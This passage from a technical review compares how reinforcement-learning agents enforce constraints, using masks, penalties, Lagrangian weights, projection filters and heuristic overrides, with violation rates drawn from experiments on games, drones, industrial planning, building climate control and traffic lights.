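The mask sped up learning more clearly in a second environment, a dungeon of five rooms in which the agent has to open doors and find a staircase. By default, this environment deducts 0.01 points for an invalid action that takes no game time. Agents with the recurrent network reached the maximum return of 1 after 16% of the training with a mask and 29% without one. For the hybrid network, the figures were 63% and 84%. With both networks, the unmasked agents ended with the same return as the masked ones.

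In μRTS, by contrast, agents without a mask learned almost nothing on the larger maps. Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of the difference in results. A random action in Craftax is valid at least 12% of the time, but on the 24×24 μRTS map a random choice of unit is valid only 0.35% of the time, and the rest of the action must also be valid. The Craftax agents also trained for 2,000 times as many steps. The runs by Hou and colleagues suggest that both factors matter, since doubling the training made the small penalty work on the 10×10 map but not on the larger ones.

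### Combining a mask with a penalty

Some tasks call for both masks and penalties. In the puzzle studied in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026), the agent sorts pieces from a board into four buckets according to a rule it must discover. One version has 144 actions, one for each pair of a square and a bucket. A mask removes plainly impossible actions, such as moving a piece from an empty square. The agent loses 1 point for a move that the hidden rule rejects and earns 0 for an accepted move. Masking the rejected moves would reveal the rule, so the agent has to learn it from the penalties.

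*VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess, combines the methods differently, by adding the list of permitted moves to the state. The model can still pick a move outside the list, but it then receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends at once. As the penalty grows without bound, the list becomes as binding for the best policy as an ordinary mask. Changing the list between attempts at the same position can also steer which moves the model explores.

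## Experiments in physical control and operations: filters against learned constraints

A game program can list the legal moves, but a drone's designer has to work out, from a model of the drone and the wind, which motor settings will keep it within its limits. Filters for physical systems are therefore harder to build than masks for games, and penalties and Lagrangian methods look more attractive because they need no model. Researchers have compared filters with these methods on balancing tasks, simulated robots, industrial planning and building control, almost always in simulation.

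### Filters on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on two balancing tasks: keeping an inverted pendulum upright and holding a drone in place despite random disturbances. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state and the agent controls two quantities.

The experiments used five algorithms, each trained with ten seeds. TD3 and SAC pick actions from a continuous range, while DQN estimates the value of each action on a short list. The other two were versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete actions. All the filters used the same precomputed safe set and approved an action only if it was certain to keep the system inside that set.

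The filtered agents never broke a limit, but unfiltered agents broke limits during training on both tasks, even after their performance had levelled off. In 30 test episodes on the drone task, three of the unfiltered algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96%.

Krasowski and colleagues do not say what this rate counts, but it is most likely the share of steps, because the reported standard deviations are only 1 to 3 percentage points. If each episode counted as either safe or unsafe, an average of 94% would come with a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the rate does count steps, a drone that drifts out of its safe region early and never returns would have a rate like this after a single mistake.

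Among the other unfiltered agents, the discrete-action version of PPO had no violations in the drone tests, and no agent had any in the pendulum tests. An agent may need a filter while it is exploring and then never trigger it again.

The filtered agents had no violations in 30 episodes. That result alone is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10% of episodes, but the safety proof also applies here because the simulated disturbances always stayed within the limit that the filter assumes. The experiment mainly confirms that the software behaves as proved.

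The next table gives average test rewards on the drone task, where values closer to zero are better. Parentheses show the share of steps at which the filter changed the agent's action. "Replacement" means that the filter substituted a random safe action, and "penalty" means that the agent also lost reward whenever the filter changed its action.

| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Replacement, penalty | Projection | Projection, penalty |
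|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (continuous) | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO (list) | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |

Agents got more reward with replacement than with projection under three of these four algorithms, and under DQN (−0.05 against −0.09). Replacement also intervened less often. With SAC, it changed one in twenty actions, while projection changed about half. Projection leaves the drone at the edge of the permitted region, while the random safe action used in replacement often moves it further inside.

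The penalty raised the average reward by about 0.03 for both kinds of filter. Most of the gain came from the two versions of PPO, and the penalty made little difference to SAC. A constant penalty worked here without careful tuning, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may be more sensitive to the choice of penalty.

With continuous PPO, a fixed fallback controller did better than random replacement (−0.27 against −0.39), but it did worse with the other three algorithms in the table. In an energy-management study cited in the same paper, Ceusters and colleagues found that the fallback did better than random replacement. Which substitute works best probably depends on how well the fallback controller performs the task itself.

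How the algorithm learned from corrections mattered more. When PPO recorded the substituted action as if the agent had chosen it, the filter still replaced 82% to 86% of the agent's actions in the tests, and the reward fell to about −0.42. TD3 and SAC, which can learn from actions chosen by any source, trained on the same kind of records and needed corrections at only 5% to 7% of steps. This fits the expectation that PPO should learn from the actions it proposes itself.

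### Masks for continuous actions

A mask for a list of actions deletes entries. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze every proposal into the permitted part:

executed action = lowest permitted value + (proposal − lowest possible value) × permitted width ÷ full width

Requiring both ranges to have the same centre can exclude many safe settings. Suppose a motor setting can run from 0 to 100 and anything from 40 to 90 is safe. The widest safe range centred on 50 is 40 to 60, so the mask excludes 60% of the safe settings.

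With two controls, the permitted region must also be a rectangle. If a drone can safely use more thrust when it tilts less, the true safe region is slanted, and a rectangle inside it leaves out safe combinations near the corners. More flexible shapes would leave out fewer, but the software would have to solve an optimisation problem to fit them.

This mask performed well on the pendulum and unevenly on the drone. With TD3, it earned −0.16, more than any of the TD3 agents with replacement or projection. With continuous PPO, it earned −0.43, which was better than no filter (−0.86) but close to the worst result for any filtered agent with that algorithm. The rectangle can't fully explain the weak results, because masks also did worse than random replacement with the two algorithms that pick from a list, which involve no squeezing. With those algorithms, masked PPO earned −0.25 and masked DQN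 earned −0.15.

Evidence from driving is just as mixed. Krasowski and colleagues report that, in a cruise control study by Brosowsky and colleagues, the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In Wang's comparison, a masked agent reached its goal less often than a projected one, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

### An override against a Lagrangian penalty

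None of these tests included an agent that learns its limits through a Lagrangian penalty. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a drone moving in a vertical plane. The agent chooses a control and how long to hold it before checking the system again. Longer holds reduce communication and computing, but the pole falls if the agent waits too long.

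The filter is a form of action replacement that engineers call run-time assurance. It predicts the angle at the agent's next decision. If the prediction exceeds a limit (8.6° for the pendulum, 12° for the pole and 9.6° for the drone), a conventional controller takes over and checks again after the shortest possible interval. The Lagrangian agent receives a penalty based on the same prediction, with a weight that adjusts automatically during training, but nothing blocks its actions.

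Both agents used DQN, with three seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. The table shows the share of time steps in which the angle exceeded the limit. The "best version" is the one saved when the average reward per step was highest, so it isn't necessarily the safest.

| Task | Lagrangian, best version | Lagrangian, end of training | Override, both versions | Steps overridden, best version / end |
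|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% ± 3.81 | 43.49% ± 48.55 | 0% | 0.37% / 0.51% |
| Cart and pole | 0% | 0.26% ± 0.20 | 0% | 0.04% / 11.61% |
| Drone | 35.40% ± 5.86 | 59.35% ± 12.54 | 0% | 1.96% / 12.23% |

These percentages measure the share of flight time the drone spends breaking the constraint, not how often it crashes. An episode ends early only if the drone tilts by more than 30° or flies too far away, so a drone that spends a third of its flight tilted at 11° would have a rate of about 33% and might never crash.

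On the cart and pole, by contrast, the low violation rates understate the agents' failures. An episode ends as soon as the pole passes 12°, which is also the limit for the override, so a breach can add only one step to the count, however serious. At the end of training, the Lagrangian agents had a violation rate of just 0.26%, yet many of their episodes ended early.

The pendulum results varied widely between seeds. The three seeds were beyond the limit in 43.49% of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 48.55 points, so the worst one must have been beyond it in at least 96% of steps, while the other two averaged about 17% or less. Someone who trained a single agent this way could have got either result.

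Haroon and colleagues prove that a combined measure of all the state variables does not grow when the conventional controller steps in. This is narrower than their claim that the override has zero violations by construction, because one variable, such as the angle, can still increase briefly while the combined measure falls. The proof also uses a simplified linear model of each system, so the evidence for zero violations comes partly from the tests.

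They deliberately went beyond the proof with a drone that moves in three dimensions and has 12 state variables. At the shortest interval they chose, the conventional controller is no longer guaranteed to reduce the combined measure, but the trained agent never needed that controller in the tests. A Lagrangian agent also had no violations on this task, and it held its controls for about as long as the trained agent did.

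Both agents on the 3D drone used SAC instead of DQN. Haroon and colleagues think that SAC's tendency to vary its choices kept the Lagrangian agent away from the limit. If so, some of the violations in the table are due to DQN rather than the Lagrangian method. They tested the 3D drone with only one seed, so this is weak evidence that a Lagrangian agent with SAC is safe.

In their best versions, agents with an override held each control for longer on average than Lagrangian agents: 0.385 against 0.304 seconds on the pendulum, 0.308 against 0.149 on the cart and pole, and 0.281 against 0.188 on the drone. Agents trained with neither an override nor a penalty for triggering one also used shorter holds, between 0.167 and 0.266 seconds. A reliable backup apparently lets an agent learn strategies, such as longer holds, that would otherwise be too risky.

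The override also helped when the model was wrong. When the researchers made the cart and pole 30% lighter without retraining the agent, the override intervened in 13.91% of steps, up from almost none. The system stayed stable, but the average hold fell by 37%.

### Three ways to adjust the penalty weight

The Lagrangian agents above used the standard rule for updating the penalty weight, which reacts slowly. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two faster rules. The PID version, named after the controllers used in thermostats and cruise control, also reacts to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how quickly it is rising. Their own ADRC version adds a running estimate of everything else that affects the cost. It also lowers the cost limit gradually from the agent's starting level, so the weight doesn't jump at the start.

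The table shows the share of training episodes in which PPO agents exceeded a cost budget of 25, averaged over five seeds. In each task, a simulated car or racing car has to press buttons, drive in a circle, reach a goal or push a box. In most tasks, costs come from entering hazard zones.

| Task | Standard | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 89.77% ± 19.38 | 85.09% ± 16.67 | 50.16% ± 17.08 |
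| Car, circle | 46.74% ± 20.16 | 52.78% ± 17.62 | 21.35% ± 13.09 |
| Racing car, goal | 80.87% ± 19.17 | 72.30% ± 24.96 | 47.08% ± 21.58 |
| Racing car, push | 57.91% ± 22.12 | 70.84% ± 23.97 | 47.28% ± 17.05 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its lead of 35 to 40 points on the button task is about twice the spread between seeds, but its lead over the standard rule on the racing car's push task is only half the spread, which is weak evidence with five seeds. Even ADRC went over budget in about half of the training episodes on three of the four tasks.

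PID was worse than the standard rule on two tasks, so a more sophisticated update does not always help. ADRC also needed tuning. On the racing car's goal task, varying one ADRC setting between 0.01 and 1 moved the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

The violation rate depended more on the robot than on the controller. When a four-legged robot had to reach a goal or push a box, all three controllers kept the violation rate of PPO agents below 0.5%. The robot may explain this low rate better than the penalties do, because a robot that is slow to learn to walk won't often reach a hazard.

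The results also depended on the learning algorithm. On the racing car's goal task, ADRC lowered the rate to 34% with TRPO, a close relative of PPO. With TD3, it lowered the rate only to 71%, compared with 75% under the standard rule.

All of these figures come from training, when some violations are unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues also measured finished policies on a simulated swimming robot. PID agents exceeded the limit in 28% of cases with PPO and 38% with TRPO, compared with 14% and 12% for ADRC agents. The average cost was below 25 in all four groups, so the agents had satisfied the constraint they trained on, which limits only the average.

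These rates aren't comparable with those of Haroon and colleagues, who count steps beyond an angle limit after training. An agent that spends 35% of its steps beyond a limit would break a strict rule in almost every episode. An agent that exceeds a budget of 25 in 90% of its episodes may still spend only a small share of its steps in a hazard zone.

### Planning problems from industry

Industrial planning has more complicated rules than balancing a pole. A power plant that shuts down may have to stay off for several hours, and the fuel in a tank must meet several quality limits at once. The benchmark by Ramanujam and colleagues covers such problems, and its costs record quite different kinds of breaches. The last column of the table shows whether any algorithm met their standard of reasonable optimality, which requires low cost and high reward.

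| Problem | What adds to the cost | Did any algorithm solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Orders above capacity, stock outside its bounds, too large a backlog | Yes |
| Compressor maintenance | Repairs too early or too late, running during a repair, missed demand | Yes |
| Power plant scheduling | Switching on or off too soon, changing output too fast, overloaded lines | Yes |
| Grid with batteries | Settings or readings outside their range, supply that doesn't match demand | Yes |
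| Blending | Stock outside its bounds, filling and emptying a blender at once, blends of the wrong quality | No |
| Chemical production (two versions) | Stock outside its bounds, tasks without free equipment, batches that are too large | No |

The main results sum the costs of all constraints in a problem, so they show which problems are hard but not which rule the agents broke most. Ramanujam and colleagues blame the failures on the shape of the permitted region. In the chemical plant, a small change in a batch size can use up equipment or material that another task needs later, making a nearly workable plan impossible. In blending, the quality of a mixture depends nonlinearly on the flows.

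The agents solved power plant scheduling and compressor maintenance, which both involve on/off decisions, so these decisions alone don't explain the failures. The power plant scheduling test was small, with five generators and no network between them, and the environment automatically repaired schedules that switched a generator too soon. This repair acted as a filter because the forbidden schedule never took effect, though the agent still received a penalty for attempting it.

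No algorithm was reliable in every environment. The main comparison covers eight algorithms and eight environments, counting a version of the maintenance problem with random breakdowns. Of the 64 combinations, only 22 stayed within the budget. The best algorithm, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, did so in five environments and reached reasonable optimality in three.

The problems have solutions that break no rules. For the deterministic environments, Ramanujam and colleagues computed the best possible reward with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that enforces every constraint exactly. Such a program is the safer choice when the rules are written as equations and the future is known. A learned policy is worth considering when the problem changes too quickly or is too uncertain to solve afresh each time.

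### Heating and cooling, where projection fell behind

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian penalty and projection on the same task. Every five minutes, the agent sets the airflow and heating in each zone of a simulated building. It should keep zone temperatures within a comfort band while keeping energy costs and carbon emissions low. The overall loss gives comfort a weight of 0.6, and energy costs and emissions 0.2 each.

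They first tested controllers that do not learn but use a model to choose the cheapest action at each step, either under a hard comfort limit or with a penalty for each degree outside the comfort band. These tests show how large the penalty has to be when learning does not complicate the result. The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths (lower is better).

| Treatment of comfort | 30 scenarios used for tuning | 48 new buildings |
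|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The result matches the theory of exact penalties. Above a threshold, the penalty and the hard limit lead to nearly the same behaviour, and below it the controller gives up comfort to save energy. But the threshold varies between buildings. A weight of 10,000 was the best choice in the first set but was 3.9% worse in the second. A weight of 3,000 went from slightly worse than the hard limit to nearly five times its loss. A designer who tunes a penalty on known buildings can't be sure that it will be large enough for the next one.

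The hard limit is better only if comfort deserves the weight the loss gives it. Chen and colleagues estimate that giving up one unit of comfort saves about 0.15 units of weighted cost, a quarter of the 0.6 that the loss adds for that lost comfort. When they recalculated the results with a much lower weight on comfort, a small penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%.

They then trained PPO agents in three ways. The fixed-penalty agent's reward was the negative of the challenge's own loss. The Lagrangian agent received the same reward, but with a comfort weight that rose while comfort was too poor. For the third agent, a filter projected each choice of airflow and heating onto the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the zone within its band. If no such choice existed, the agent's original action went ahead, so the filter doesn't guarantee comfort.

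Chen and colleagues measure a comfort loss, which depends on how far temperatures are outside the band and how many people are present. They do not report a violation rate. The table shows the total loss in thousandths per step on four scenarios not used in training, with the comfort loss in parentheses.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
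| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1,200,000 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3,000,000 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept people comfortable from the start. At the first test, the projected agent's comfort loss was about 150 times lower than the other two agents', and it had the lowest total loss for the first 400,000 steps. The Lagrangian agent caught up at 1.2 million steps and had half the projected agent's loss at 3 million. By then, the projected agent was the worst of the three overall.

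Comfort loss stayed flat throughout, so the filter did not fail. The projected agent got worse because its energy use and emissions rose in both training and tests. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. One possible cause is a form of action aliasing in which PPO credits the action the agent proposed, although the building received a different one.

The evidence for this late decline is thin. The figures up to 400,000 steps come from three seeds, but later figures come from two runs per method. The researchers also restarted part of the training algorithm at 1.2 million steps. However, both projected runs showed the decline, which was gradual and did not begin at the restart.

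The fixed penalty failed for a different reason. Its weight was about four times the reward lost by keeping the zones comfortable, so the best policy would have kept them comfortable, but the agent didn't find it. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single reward for the whole building makes it hard to tell which zone caused a problem. The Lagrangian method may have helped by strengthening the signal, since its weight rose from 1 to between 50 and 61.

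The weight kept growing because the method measured success against a comfort target that was met during training only when the simulated building was almost empty. With a different target or step size, the Lagrangian agent might have done better or worse.

All three learned policies did much worse than the controllers that planned with a model. On the challenge's hidden test buildings, the policies saved at 1.2 million steps had losses of 0.0585 with a fixed penalty, 0.0354 with the Lagrangian method and 0.0499 with projection, compared with 0.0119 for the planner with a hard limit. A model good enough to build a projection filter may also be good enough to choose the action.

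### Trials on real equipment

None of the violation rates above come from a physical machine. Krasowski and colleagues searched the literature on methods with hard guarantees and found 620 papers, of which 47 qualified. Only about six of those seem to have included physical experiments, which used small drones, robot arms and vehicles. One of the vehicles was a model racing car whose projection filter computed all the positions the car might reach.

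The substitute action that works best on real machines may differ from the one that works best in simulation. The survey reports that Fisac and colleagues, who worked with drones, argue that a filter in an uncertain environment should choose the action that takes the system furthest from danger. Projection instead stays as close as possible to the action the agent chose, which leaves no margin if the model is slightly wrong.

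In the 2022 commercial cooling trials, an agent controlled the cooling plants of two real buildings, and each building's own routine took over when the agent had no safe action left. The filter guaranteed only the limits on the agent's settings. It relied on predictions to enforce the limits on later sensor readings, so how often it failed can be measured only from those readings.

Counting breaches in such a trial is harder than in a simulator. If the count includes steps when the building's own routine was in control, the agent's breach rate depends partly on how good that routine is. A hot day can also push a reading past its limit whatever the controller does. Results from two buildings are weak evidence about a third, because the right penalty varied widely between the buildings that Chen and colleagues simulated.

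The filter's own log can also miss violations. If a gauge reads two degrees too low, the system can run up to two degrees over its limit without the filter stopping it or the log recording a violation. One safeguard is to check the model while the system runs. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that pairs an action mask with a monitor, which compares what the system just did with what was possible under the model. A mismatch warns the operator that the guarantee no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on cruise control, where the model is simple enough to check.

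## Experiments with heuristics as masks, overrides and advice

Designers often have a rule of thumb, such as a stock manager's usual order size or a driver's habit of turning the wheel gradually, even when they have no program that lists the legal moves and no model good enough to build a filter. They can use the rule as a mask that narrows the agent's choice, an override that replaces a bad choice, or a bonus that rewards the agent for following it.

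A mask or an override can enforce a rule because the excluded action never takes effect. If it is based on a heuristic, however, it prevents violations only where the heuristic and the rule agree. A reward bonus makes violations rarer but does not rule them out because, as *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out, reward shaping can only judge an action after the agent has carried it out.

### A heuristic that is wrong in 2% of states

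Suppose a delivery robot passes 50 junctions per trip. Each junction has one legal turn and one forbidden turn, and the environment's reward is 3 points higher for the legal one. A heuristic recommends the legal turn at 98% of junctions and the forbidden turn at the other 2%. It can be used as a mask, which permits only the recommended turn, or as a bonus, which adds points whenever the agent takes that turn. The table shows the average number of forbidden turns per trip.

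| Stage | Mask | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trips, all turns random | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Later training, one turn in ten random | 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| After training, no random turns | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The masked agent makes few mistakes, but it makes them at the same junctions forever, because it can never try the alternative. If the bad junctions are scattered at random, 64% of its trips include at least one forbidden turn. With a bonus of 1, the agent makes far more mistakes while it learns, and they occur everywhere. It eventually ignores the bad advice, since the 3 points for the legal turn outweigh the bonus. A bonus of 5 outweighs the 3 points and leads to the same permanent error as the mask. (Potential-based shaping would avoid this, as it can't change which policy is best.)

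A mask can also wrongly block the only route. If every trip passes through a junction where the mask blocks the turn the robot needs, the robot may break no rules there but never make a delivery.

### Heuristic masks in operations planning

In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested heuristic masks with PPO on three planning problems.

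In the first, a car plant wants to change paint colours as rarely as possible. Cars arrive in mixed colours, and the agent can park them in a buffer of several lanes so that cars of the same colour leave together. One mask excludes illegal moves, such as storing a car in a full lane. Two other masks force the agent to make provably optimal moves whenever they are available, such as retrieving a car that matches the current colour. A fourth makes it park each car behind one of the same colour, which is a plausible but unproven heuristic.

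With a buffer of eight lanes of eight places, agents with all four masks caused about half as many colour changes as agents with no masks, which lost 10 points for each illegal move instead. With two lanes of two places, the masks made almost no difference. This comparison does not separate the benefit of excluding illegal moves from that of the heuristics, but colour changes generally fell as the researchers added masks.

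The second problem comes closest to a test of rule-keeping. A company must keep its electricity load below 1.24 units all day, and it may switch off the air conditioning for at most three of the day's 96 quarter-hours. The agent sees a forecast of the next load and earns a reward only at the end of the day. The mask forbids switching off unless the forecast is above a threshold. Stappert and colleagues report the share of days on which the agent succeeded. Since every failure is a breach of the load limit, the remainder is a violation rate per day:

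| Forecast error (standard deviation) | No mask | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 54% | 26% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 77% | 69% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 83% | 77% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 66% |

Thresholds of 0.6 and below were as ineffective as no mask. A likely reason is that a new agent switches off at random about half the time, so it uses up its three chances after an hour and a half on average. It then has none left for the peak and never sees a success to learn from.

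The mask stops the agent from wasting its shut-offs but doesn't enforce the load limit, and it can block a shut-off that the agent needs. If the true load is about to reach 1.3 and the forecast error is 0.2, the forecast falls below 1.2 in 31% of cases, and the strictest mask then forbids switching off. Even so, the strictest mask tied for best when forecasts were perfect and did best at every other level of forecast error, apparently because wasted shut-offs did more harm than blocked ones.

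### When the heuristic is too strict

The third problem has no rule to break, but it shows how an overly strict heuristic can raise costs. Each period, the agent orders stock in multiples of 10 units, while customers want 5 units on average. A unit in storage costs 1, and a lost sale costs either 1 or 4. The heuristic orders enough to bring the stock, including orders on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask allows any order within 10 units of the heuristic's order, and the other allows only orders at least as large as the heuristic's. The table gives the average cost per period.

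| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Within 10 units | At least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The masks lowered costs by 2% to 5% when lost sales were expensive, but raised them by up to 16% when lost sales were cheap. Stappert and colleagues point out that the heuristic is optimal only as the cost of a lost sale approaches infinity, so when lost sales are cheap it keeps the agent away from the best policy.

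Rounding probably makes the "at least as large" mask worse. When lost sales cost little, the target level is 18. If the company has 17 units in stock or on the way, the heuristic order is 1 unit. The mask rules out ordering nothing, so the agent has to order 10 and ends up with 27. The other mask would let it order either 0 or 10.

### A mask against an override at a road junction

*Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) compares a mask with an override on the same task. The agent controls the traffic lights in a simulation of a real junction in Lemgo, Germany, by choosing among eight combinations of red and green. Safety rules determine which combination may follow which and how long each must last. For example, pedestrians must have at least 10 seconds to cross.

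In the override design, the agent may request any combination of lights, and a safety layer ignores illegal requests. The safety layer then keeps the lights as they are, or moves to the next combination if the current one has reached its time limit. In the mask design, the agent can choose only legal combinations. A third design adds comfort rules to the mask. These prevent sequences such as stopping one stream of traffic and then giving it a green light again. Such sequences may be efficient, but they irritate the drivers who are still waiting.

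None of the designs can execute an illegal change, so the comparison measures traffic flow. Müller and Sabatelli trained five agents per design and report the average reward of the best three. The other columns are derived from their results for each agent. Values closer to zero are better.

| Design | Best three agents | All five agents | Worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | −749.1 | −962.5 | −1,331.7 |
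| Mask | −707.1 | −720.7 | −757.5 |
| Mask with comfort rules | −749.6 | −756.9 | −770.7 |

The mask's advantage over the safety layer is mainly reliability. Two safety-layer agents got stuck in a much worse way of running the junction, which happened to none of the ten masked agents. The average of the best three agents leaves those two out, so by that measure the safety layer looks as good as the mask with comfort rules.

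The comfort rules reduced the reward by about 5% and made the agents more alike. Müller and Sabatelli don't report how often the plain mask produced irritating sequences, so the benefit to drivers remains unmeasured. With the plain mask, the agents also learned to favour vehicles over pedestrians. Among the best three agents, the longest pedestrian waits averaged 18.7 seconds with the plain mask, compared with 14.1 with the safety layer.

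Early in training, the rewards of the masked agents dropped sharply. The worst run fell to about −10,500 per episode with the plain mask and −7,500 with comfort rules, before recovering to around −1,800. The safety-layer agents had no such drop, and Müller and Sabatelli leave the cause to future research. At a real junction, an agent could obey every safety rule and still cause long queues while it learns.

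### Limiting how fast a car can steer

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a mask based on the habit of turning the wheel gradually. The simulated car can choose from 11 steering positions and two throttle settings. The mask permits only steering positions within two steps of the current one, which leaves at most 10 of the 22 combinations.

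On routes with a single turn, the masked agent reached its goal in 25% of drives and the unmasked agent in 75%. On straight routes, the masked agent succeeded in 100% of drives and the unmasked agent in 50%. Each agent completed 35 of the 55 test drives. The agents drove each route five times and always took their most likely action, so the large differences between route types may come from only a few routes. The masked agent stayed closer to the centre of the lane on most types of route, but it needed 2.8 million training steps to reach a set reward, compared with 1.9 million for the unmasked agent.

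In another version with nearly the same heuristic, the agent picked a change in steering of up to two notches instead of a steering position. It reached the same reward after 1.0 million steps and completed 43 of the 55 drives. How a designer builds a heuristic into the agent can evidently matter as much as the heuristic's content. Delavari and colleagues don't report collisions or lane departures, so their results can't show which version was safest.

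### Overrides in video games

Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, wrote safety rules such as "if a car is close and directly above you, do not go up" for five games. When the agent picks an action that breaks a rule, the software replaces it with a random safe one. If no action is safe, the software lets the agent take any action. One version checks only the agent's random exploratory moves, and the other also checks the moves it has learned.

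Both versions reduced deaths and collisions during training in all five games, but by less in some, such as *Ms. Pac-Man*. Nikonova and colleagues show the counts only relative to an unguided agent's, so the results can't be converted into violations per step or per game. Deaths per game would also understate the benefit in games with a fixed number of lives, because play normally continues until the player has lost them all. A careful agent dies just as often per game but survives longer.

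The rules account only for what happens one step ahead, so the agent can still reach dead ends like those in the water-tank example. The overrides therefore made deaths rarer but did not eliminate them.

The overrides also improved scores. When the software checked every move, the best reward rose from 2,780 to 3,820 in *Ms. Pac-Man* and from 27.3 to 30.5 in the road-crossing game *Freeway*. Nikonova and colleagues chose games where a good score requires staying safe, so these gains may not carry over to tasks where safety and reward conflict. In a simpler road-crossing game, an agent trained with a collision penalty instead of an override did no better than an agent with neither, while the agents with overrides learned the game.

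### Rules taken from the agent itself

A designer who has no heuristic can try to extract one from a trained agent. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, did this in six *Pac-Man* levels and five driving tasks:

1. They recorded 600 episodes of a trained agent and used a rule-learning program to find patterns, such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north".
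2. They extended each rule by symmetry, in this case to walls in the other three directions.
3. They ran the agent with each extended set of rules and kept those that significantly raised its reward.
4. They combined the useful sets one at a time, as long as the reward kept rising.

The rules raised the average reward by between 20% and 52% in the *Pac-Man* levels, where doubling the training time barely raised it. In one driving task, the rules raised the reward from 48 to 194, while doubling the training time raised it to 74. The agents had evidently not applied some of what they learned in one situation to similar ones.

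Most rule sets did not help, however. Only 5% to 16% passed the test in step 3, and at the 5% level up to one in twenty useless sets will pass by chance. In three of the driving tasks, randomly generated rules passed more often than the extracted ones. Tappler and colleagues measure reward, so the experiment shows that such rules can improve an agent but not that they reduce violations. An extracted rule describes what the agent usually does, which may not be allowed.

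*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) illustrates why testing the rules is essential. In the paper, an agent derived rules from its own behaviour every 50 episodes, and a mask then forced it to take the actions those rules prescribed. Later rules came from behaviour under the mask, so each rule produced the evidence that confirmed it. Across eight seeds and six rounds, the agent never dropped a rule or changed its prescribed action.

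### Masks and bonuses on the same task

*The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of a mask with reward shaping. The agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It receives hints from a list of facts, such as "a key opens a door". The mask uses these facts to block pointless attempts to pick up or open things. The shaping is potential-based and rewards progress, such as carrying the key. A third version gives the agent the hints as extra inputs.

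Syed then removed or falsified the three facts that matter most. The table shows how often the mask blocked a necessary action during random play, and how fast agents learned, scored from 0 to 1. Agents without hints scored 0.39.

| Key facts supplied | Necessary actions blocked | Learning score, mask | Learning score, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Two | 28.6% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
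| One | 53.3% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| None | 81.6% | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Three, all false | 81.6% | 0.00 | 0.42 |

With correct facts, the mask was slightly better than shaping, and the extra inputs made almost no difference. With one fact missing, the mask was slightly worse than no hints, and with false facts the masked agents never solved the task. False facts did no measurable harm when Syed used them for shaping. The faulty masks blocked fewer actions overall than the correct one, so the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how harmful a mask is.

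A soft mask, which discourages actions without forbidding them, raised the share of solved tasks from 30% to 47% when the agent had one key fact. When the agent had all three key facts, the mask lowered the share from 100% to 89%. A soft mask also can't guarantee that the agent avoids an action, so it suits advice better than hard rules.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still make an agent worse at finding that policy. With an agent that stores its value estimates in a table instead of a neural network, correct shaping cut the share of solved tasks from 37% to 3%, while the correct mask raised it to 51%.

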